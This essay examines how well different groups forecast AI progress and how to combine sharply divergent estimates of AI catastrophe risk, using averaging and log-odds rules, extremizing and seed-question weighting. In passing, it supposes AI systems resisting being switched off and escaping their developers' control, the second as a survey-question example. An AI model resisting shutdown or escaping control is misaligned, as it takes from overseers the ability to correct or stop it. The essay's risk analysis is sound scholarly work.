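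So these worried forecasters expected AI to advance about one and a half times as fast as it did. But the scenario described the course they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so their error was probably smaller than the grading suggests. Whether that error is large depends on how accurate everyone else's forecasts were.

### Almost everyone else was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thinks that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd estimates that events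 moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted.

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

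Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although most of his other forecasts were bolder than other people's.

These comparisons have several limitations. Todd chose which forecasts to include and was one of the forecasters. For most groups, he compares a central estimate with the outcome, which shows the direction of an error but not how confident the forecasters were. Benchmark scores and revenue also rose for largely the same reason, so the errors in forecasting them, like the errors about AI in the 2022 tournament, are not independent of one another.

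The company leaders' forecasts are especially hard to score. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Neither forecast includes criteria for judging whether it came true, so lenient and strict judges could easily disagree about both.

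Todd did not sort forecasters by worry either, but the ranking is still informative. Company leaders and *AI 2027* both ranked well, with nearly opposite reasons for predicting fast progress. Some leaders have warned about AI's dangers, but all of them sell it and stand to gain if investors expect it to improve quickly. *AI 2027* presents the same progress as a danger. Predicting rapid improvement is therefore weak evidence of pessimism, and the success of such predictions can't be credited to it.

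The ranking also has a simpler explanation, which is that when nearly everyone underestimates progress, whoever gives the highest numbers ranks first, whether they understand the subject or are merely excitable. Over these 18 months, the best evidence of understanding is correctly forecasting the exceptions. Todd and most other forecasters correctly forecast one of these, the modest effect on jobs and economic growth.

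### What the expert panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed an expert panel called LEAP every month since June 2025, and it includes many more people who aren't alarmed about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts in computing, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The researchers define in advance how each question will resolve and pay extra for accurate forecasts.

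FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between this panel and the AI Digest group. In August 2025, Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. Eight months earlier, the median AI Digest respondent had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The more worried group forecast much better here, despite having less information. But part of the difference came from the groups' starting points. The AI Digest respondents who answered late had seen OpenAI's own figure of about 25% for o3, while the panel saw 19%, close to what Epoch AI measured for the same model. On SWE-bench, the worried group's forecasts were too high.

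In the middle of 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030, about five and a half years away, but AI passed that mark within about 14 months. Forecasters made similar errors on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more by 2030. The score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

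Murphy's team has not published separate accuracy figures for more and less concerned experts. The closest available analysis looks at people with ties to effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. The team counted anyone who works on AI safety or catastrophic risk, or whose employer has received money from the movement. These people made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded, so worried experts do seem to have been more willing to take part. When the team reduced this group's weight to 12%, the panel's overall forecasts hardly changed.

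That rules out a very large difference. If everyone with such ties had forecast faster progress than everyone without them, the adjustment would have moved the panel's median from the 69th percentile of the other experts' forecasts to the 57th, and Murphy and colleagues would have noticed the shift. A moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed, because changing the weight of a minority has little effect on a median.

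Experts' forecasts did not clearly differ by field either. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 7.8% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% of forecasts and more on 4%.

By the spring of 2026 this last gap had narrowed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters now expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups still seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours at that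 success rate by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached just over three hours before the survey closed.

Superforecasters expected somewhat faster progress on software than experts did, but their views of harm could not be inferred from their forecasts of AI's abilities. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the next month, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that a single event, such as an accident or attack, would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage because of AI by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

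### Does success on capability carry over to harm?

Suppose a worrier gives a 60% chance that AI will match the best human researchers by 2030, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe if it does. A sceptic gives 10% and 2%. If we ignore catastrophes that could happen without such AI, their overall estimates of catastrophe are 12% and 0.2%, which differ by a factor of 60. If such AI arrives by 2030, their estimates become 20% and 2%, which differ by a factor of only 10.

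The more the two numbers depend on the same understanding, the more the worrier's success should count in settling the remaining tenfold gap. Suppose an observer at first thinks either person equally likely to be right about everything. The arrival of the AI favours the worrier by 6 to 1, so the observer should now put the chance of a catastrophe at about 17%. An observer who thinks that being right about the first number has nothing to do with being right about the second should stay halfway between 20% and 2%, at 11%.

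One argument for giving more weight to worried people's risk estimates if they forecast AI progress well is that both forecasts often rest on the same account of AI. Worried people commonly argue that AI will automate AI research, that its abilities will then jump, and that people will hand it power they can't take back. The first step supports the later ones, and many people dismissed the argument because they thought that step was far off. Someone who correctly foresaw how quickly models would learn to write software may also understand better than others what such models would do with more freedom.

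Sceptics have a stronger reason to change their views, which doesn't require them to trust anyone. Many have already said what they would think if AI became more capable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

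Most participants thought AI would not pass the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026. Anyone who held both views must have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing by then, because a higher chance would have put the overall risk above 0.3%. By their own reasoning, these experts should have raised their risk estimate up to fivefold once o3 passed, so underestimating AI's progress also led them to underestimate the risk. The generalists' forecasts were similar.

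But the 1.5% is itself an unchecked forecast, and doing well on a written test isn't the same as helping somebody make a virus. The experts also thought the danger depended heavily on precautions. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Skill at predicting benchmark scores is no guide to whether those precautions will be adopted.

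Forecasters have been poor at predicting what institutions will do. The AI Digest group got its Cybench forecast wrong partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, but the companies published them. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, though this did not count toward the forecast because the models had already been released.

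Misuse also requires someone who wants to cause harm. The specialists who overestimated terrorism after 2001 were mostly right about what weapons could do but overestimated the number of capable attackers, and an analyst who is right about AI's hacking skills could make the same mistake. This objection doesn't apply to accidents or loss of control, which need no attacker.

The size of the disagreement suggests that learning how capable AI will become would resolve only a small part of it. The LEAP experts estimated that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In the institute's eight-week project, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Multiplying the sceptics' estimate by five gives 0.6%, about a thirtieth of the concerned group's. The two sets of forecasts use different definitions, and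 a sceptic may think rapid progress would raise the risk more than fivefold. But both groups already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so learning that this will happen sooner would not resolve most of their disagreement.

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had near-zero correlations with long-run risk estimates, which gives little support to the idea that the two skills go together. Murphy and colleagues plan a similar check on LEAP as more of its questions resolve. It should be a much better test because hundreds of forecasters answer every month, but it will still compare accuracy with opinions about harm, not with harm itself.

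### Forecasts of harm that have come due

Hardly any forecasts of harm from AI have resolved. The AI Digest questions about OpenAI's ratings were about what models could help people do, not whether anyone was hurt. The closest to a resolved forecast of harm is the prediction that job losses and safety fears would alarm the public in 2025, and the people who made it were too pessimistic. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, so his forecast can't be marked wrong until 2030.

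Some short-range forecasts of AI catastrophe are very high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democratic norms.

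If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they all overlapped, the chance could be as low as 10%. LEAP's median expert forecasts imply a roughly 16% chance by 2031 of an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The death threshold is far lower than the other panel's. So the two panels' forecasts for the next few years may differ by a factor of five or hardly at all. By 2031 it should be clear whether any such catastrophe has happened, though people will probably still disagree about damage to democratic norms.

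The first test will come sooner, from the FBI's yearly total of cybercrime losses. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total includes fraud unrelated to AI, and it doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts.

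## How should judgments of AI risk be combined?

A government deciding on AI policy today can't wait for such forecasts to resolve, so it has to work with estimates that differ enormously. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Combining these into one number requires choosing a rule, and common rules give results from about 0.2% to 10%.

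### The rules and their results

The plain average adds the probabilities and divides by the number of judges:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

For 20% and 0.12%, it gives about 10%.

Another rule averages log-odds. It turns each probability into log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), takes the average of these figures, L, and turns that back into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Estimates of 20% and 0.12% have log-odds of −1.39 and −6.72, which average −4.06, or a probability of 1.7%. Averaging log-odds gives a midpoint whose odds differ from those of each estimate by the same factor. Here the two estimates have odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, and the midpoint is about 1 to 58.

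The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are put in order. With only two numbers it equals the average, but the project had 22 participants. Every sceptic finished at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%. That figure depends heavily on the organizers' choice of eleven people from each side. With twice as many sceptics, the median would have been one of the sceptics' estimates.

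A collector can also give some judges more weight than others, usually based on past accuracy. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the weighted average is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, and the same weights can be used to average log-odds. One method that Mellers and colleagues describe in their 2023 review recalculates the group's forecast without each person in turn and keeps only the people who make it more accurate.

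Finally, whoever combines the forecasts can push the result towards 0 or 1, which researchers call extremizing. They usually do this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Mellers and colleagues give an example in which 70% might become 90% and 30% might become 10%.

The table applies these rules to two pairs of estimates. The second pair comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

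| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 3% and 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 1.7% |
| Plain average, 60% of the weight on the lower estimate | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Average of log-odds | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Average of log-odds, 60% of the weight on the lower estimate | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Average of log-odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 0.23% | 0.11% |

The choice between the two averages changes the result sixfold for the first pair, but correcting for temperament would probably change it much less. Suppose trait anxiety correlates 0.1 with people's log-odds, and the estimates have the same spread as in the earlier model of who joins a field. A group one standard deviation more anxious than average would then state odds about 16% too high. Correcting for this would lower the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 17.7%, the plain average from 10% to 8.9%, and the log-odds average from 1.7% to 1.6%.

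### How much the judges know in common

Which rule is right depends on where the judges' numbers come from. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the situations in which each formula gives the correct answer. The plain average is correct when only one of several alternatives applies and we don't know which. When the judges share a starting estimate but have seen independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the starting estimate counts only once:

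combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

where o₁ and o₂ are the judges' odds and π is the starting probability.

Suppose two specialists both begin with a 2% estimate of a laboratory catastrophe. Each then finds records of accidents that are 6.5 times as likely to exist if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and raises the estimate to 12%. If they found the same records, the combined estimate should be 12%. If they found different, independent records, it should be 46%. No average of two 12% estimates can be 46%, and someone who sees only the estimates can't tell which case applies.

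Combining two experts' estimates can give a result above or below both of them, depending on the probability they started from. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a discussion forum, gives the example of two experts who each arrive at 25% from independent evidence. If both started at 50%, the evidence counts against the event and the combined estimate is 10%. If both started at 10%, the evidence favours the event and the combined estimate is 50%.

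Extremizing is a rough substitute for multiplying odds when nobody knows exactly how much the judges' evidence overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes a range from averaging, when forecasters have the same information, to strong extremizing, when they have none in common. In one of its examples, the best combined forecast is two-thirds if the information mostly overlaps and four-fifths if it doesn't.

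Results from the Good Judgment Project fit this account. Mellers and colleagues report that forecasts from a large crowd working separately needed heavy extremizing, and forecasts from ordinary teams needed less. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who shared and discussed what they found, needed none. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) likewise reports that superforecaster teams often needed little or no extremizing.

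Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how well someone can combine experts' estimates without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. They measured each method by the improvement it guarantees over the starting estimate, as a share of the improvement available to someone who knows everything the experts know. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and moving the average away from a known starting estimate guarantees 76%. With seven experts, the figures fall to 14%, 25% and 31%.

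These guarantees require each extra piece of information to be worth less than the one before. Without a condition like this, no method works. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin tosses, and an event happens only if the tosses differ. Both experts will say 50%, although together they know the answer.

For AI catastrophe, nobody knows the starting estimate either. Extremizing usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, which assumes that 50% is what people would say with no evidence. If L₀ is the starting estimate in log-odds and γ is the factor, the general version is

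L₀ + γ(L − L₀).

Extremizing a log-odds average of 1.7% by a factor of 1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.23% when pushing it away from 50%, but raises it to 6.7% when pushing it away from a starting estimate of 0.1%. Mellers and colleagues also warn that extremizing can be harmful for events such as wars and pandemics, where a few cases are vastly worse than the rest and a calm record can be misleading. I don't recommend it here because there is so little agreement on the starting estimate.

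### When the question is which camp to believe

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for a common situation, in which one of several experts has weighed all the available evidence correctly, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert is right. The best estimate is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each expert is to be the right one. The post adds that expected losses grow in proportion to probability, so if the event is important, the chance that the higher estimate is right should count for a lot.

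The log-odds average is very sensitive to very small probabilities. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the plain average of their forecast and the concerned group's 20% would still be 10%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.7% to 0.0016%. A single forecast of zero makes the log-odds average zero whatever the other forecasts are, and seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave a forecast of zero for extinction from AI.

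The plain average has the opposite weakness. If nine judges say 0.1% and one says 90%, the plain average is 9.1%, while the log-odds average is 0.25% and the median is 0.1%. One reader of the post imagined nine people who correctly say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance, and one who says one in ten. The average, about 1%, makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with a case in which people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine of them see a long sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both cases, but the outlier is right only about the virus.

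Averages of log-odds can also sum to less than 100% when they shouldn't. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds average is about 32.5% for each, or about 97% in total. Scaling the figures up to sum to 100% fixes this, but then the forecast for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. This could matter to an agency that combines forecasts of several causes of catastrophe.

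On ordinary questions the log-odds average seems to do better than the plain average. Readers of the post report that both it and the median beat the plain average on resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. One of them also ran a simulation in which all the experts watched the same stream of evidence and each stopped at a random moment. Averaging log-odds did best in most settings, because the experts with more extreme forecasts had usually watched for longer. But few questions on sites like Metaculus divide people into two camps whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

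Keeping the two camps equally weighted as new evidence arrives would also be a mistake. Suppose a warning sign appears that everyone agrees is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The concerned group's 20% rises to 56% and the sceptics' 0.12% to 0.6%, which average 28%. But applying the same evidence to the old average of 10% gives 36%. The results differ because the concerned group thought the sign more likely to appear, and so deserves more weight once it does. Raising its weight from 50% to about 64% makes both methods give 36%. The log-odds average needs no reweighting, since it gives 8% whether the evidence is applied before or after averaging.

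A plain average seems the better way to combine the two AI camps' estimates. After weeks of reading and discussion, each side could summarize the other's case well, so they probably had much the same evidence and disagreed about how to reason from it. If so, their odds shouldn't be multiplied, and the main uncertainty is which way of reasoning to trust. Within a camp, where people reason alike and differ partly by chance, the median or the log-odds average is a sensible summary.

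The 10% figure comes from giving each camp an even chance of being right, but the organizers picked both groups for their views, so 10% isn't necessarily the right estimate. Someone who gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right should say 2.1%, and someone who gives them 99% should say 0.3%. Even a person who strongly favours the sceptics should therefore be well above their 0.12%, unless that person is almost certain the sceptics are right.

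### Adjusting the estimates first

Anyone combining these estimates might first discount those of worried experts for their temperament, but nobody has measured how large the discount should be. No tournament has published a link between anxiety and accuracy, and studies conflict on whether people in AI safety and effective altruism are more anxious than others. The 16% used above is a guess from a weak correlation in a laboratory experiment that used screams and shapes.

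Correcting for self-selection is more promising in principle, because the effect could be large. But the size of the correction depends on how high people's estimates had to be for them to join the field, which nobody has observed. In the model where people had all read the same material and joined if their estimates passed some threshold, suppose the field's average estimate is 12%.

| Estimate needed to join | Average of everyone who read the material |
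|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 7% | 0.4% |

A small change in the assumed threshold greatly changes the answer. If people joined the field because they had found better evidence, its 12% estimate needs no correction.

The table's figures also depend on the assumed spread of opinion. A collector who also varied the spread could justify almost any figure below 12%, including whichever one they had in mind beforehand.

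Researchers have measured forecasters' past accuracy, but weighting judgments by it currently changes little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so weights based on that result would be nearly equal. Even giving superforecasters 60% of the weight would lower the combined extinction estimate only from 1.7%, the plain average of the two groups' estimates, to 1.4%.

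The weights also depend on which questions are used to set them. On the four AI questions, the experts assigned the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Using only those questions and giving the experts three-quarters of the weight would raise the arithmetic average to 2.3%. Using the climate questions would lower it.

Expertise in a field and confidence are poor grounds for giving a forecaster's judgment extra weight. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. People with expertise in a project's field were no more accurate than other people, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, which supports weighting judgments by people's track records where they exist.

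Strictly weighting judgments by forecasters' track records would now favour the specialized AI systems that match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander adds that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. But researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary questions, and questions about extinction are among the least ordinary.

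### Seed questions

Researchers can test experts before asking them for the forecast they need. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk. The organizer asks the experts seed questions from their own field. The organizer knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Himmelstein and colleagues mention the method as one way to judge forecasters who have no record yet.

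For each seed question, an expert typically estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. If the expert is well calibrated, then over twenty questions about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert above scores 1. A worrier who consistently overestimates dangers might have five true values below the lowest number, twelve in the lower middle range, three in the upper middle range and none above the highest number. This worrier would score about 0.001. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

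Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%. On a measure that rewards both calibration and precision, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The advantage came from precision, as the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated on the held-out questions.

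The classical model gives less weight to people with a steady bias but doesn't correct the bias, so the worrier in the example might rank every danger perfectly and still lose almost all influence. A collector who wants to keep that person's knowledge can instead use the seed questions to measure the bias and correct later forecasts for it.

Detecting a judge's bias takes many questions when the probabilities are small. Suppose a judge gives a 4% chance to events that happen 2% of the time. Over 500 questions, the judge's forecasts imply twenty events but only about ten will happen, which would probably be enough to reveal the bias. Twenty questions would almost certainly be too few, because seeing no events would be unsurprising at either rate.

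The seed questions also have to resemble the real one. Anxious people seem to overestimate most strongly the particular danger they fear, and mainly the harm that follows an event. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated on questions about benchmark scores and still have a large bias about catastrophe. Questions about how often AI incidents cause deaths or large losses would be closer, and simulated disasters could supply enough rare events. There are no seed questions for extinction itself, so any correction depends on assuming that the bias measured on other questions carries over.

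### Is it fair to discount the worried camp?

Unworried forecasters may be biased too, and discounting only the worried ones ignores this. The superforecasters, who gave the lower risks in 2022, also underestimated AI progress the most. Suppose someone combining the forecasts halves the concerned group's odds to correct for excessive worry and doubles the sceptics' odds to correct for excessive calm. The two corrections cancel in the log-odds average, which stays at 1.7%, while the plain average falls from 10% to 5.7%. With only the first correction, the plain average would fall to 5.6% and the log-odds average to 1.2%, and the drop in the log-odds average would result entirely from correcting only one side.

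A researcher who thinks AI systems will resist being switched off usually gives reasons, and the researcher's anxiety makes those reasons neither better nor worse. Someone who can assess them learns almost nothing more from a personality test. Likewise, it is a mistake to dismiss a sceptic as complacent.

A minister who can't assess the reasons behind the numbers has to treat them as testimony, and can fairly ask how reliable they are. Answering that doesn't require judging any individual forecaster. People can learn to discount the Weather Channel's low forecasts of rain without knowing anything about its meteorologists. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters on average overestimated the size of effects in social science studies, and a reader can allow for that without deciding which forecasters were at fault.

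Researchers can do the same with groups of forecasters. The bias, information and noise model estimates bias for whole groups, and *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of a million resolved questions that does so too. Such corrections apply equally to both camps and depend on their past forecasting records. But they require resolved questions of the relevant kind, so for now they are much better supported for forecasts of AI progress than for forecasts of extinction.

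### Can discussion do the combining?

If the people with the best estimates could persuade everyone else, there would be no need for a formula to combine judgments. Discussion seems to help on questions that resolve soon. Mellers and colleagues report that in each of the Good Judgment Project's four years, forecasters who worked in teams of about 10 to 15 outperformed those who worked alone. Team members could share news, explain their reasoning and argue about the odds.

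That doesn't show that the most accurate members were the most persuasive, since teams might improve just by collecting more news. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025) examines persuasion and accuracy together in geopolitical forecasts. For catastrophic risks, neither the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran nor the eight-week project changed either side's views much.

Discussion also changes which rule a collector should use to combine forecasts. Judges who have talked for weeks share more evidence than judges who have never met, so there is less reason to extremize their combined forecast. If they have also started to copy one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Organizers can track both effects by recording everyone's estimates before and after the discussion, as in the 2022 tournament.

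### Better ways to collect the numbers

Since the choice of rule can change the result sixfold, organizers should publish each group's estimates separately, along with how widely its members differ. Readers can then apply a different rule or different weights, which they can't do with a single combined number. The 2022 tournament's organizers deliberately published their estimates this way. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* summarizes the aim as "Experts think this; accurate forecasters think this." Organizers who do publish a combined number should name the rule and show what another rule would give.

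Organizers also need to define the population they are sampling. In the earlier model of self-selection, about a quarter of the people who read the material joined the field, with an average estimate of 12%, and the rest averaged 1%. Giving the two groups equal weight yields 6.5% as a plain average or 3.6% in log-odds. Weighting them by their true sizes in log-odds recovers the 2% at the centre of everyone's opinions, but this requires knowing how many people were in each group. A list of everyone invited also lets organizers check who declined, as organizers of the expert panel LEAP did with people linked to effective altruism.

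Asking people for their estimates of AI risk before they join the field would help most with the selection problem. AI safety courses and fellowships could ask every applicant, including those they reject, and ask again a few years later. The same form could include a worry questionnaire that takes about five minutes. Researchers could then distinguish self-selection from learning and see whether worry played a part.

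Surveys should also ask about probability and severity separately. A single rating of how serious a risk is mixes the two, and even the weather professionals who had a separate scale for severity let severity affect their likelihood ratings. It helps to divide the question, for example by asking for the chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control and then for the chance that an escape kills a tenth of humanity. Surveys should also give forecasters a separate place to urge caution, such as a question about how much to spend on prevention.

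The decision-maker then adds caution once, by comparing the probability with a threshold. If a safety measure would cost 0.5% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. Both averages of the two camps' estimates, 10% and 1.7%, are above that threshold. If the measure cost 5% of the loss, only the plain average of 10% would support it, and the government would have to decide how likely the concerned camp is to be right. If it cost 15%, neither average would support it, although the concerned camp's own estimate of 20% would.
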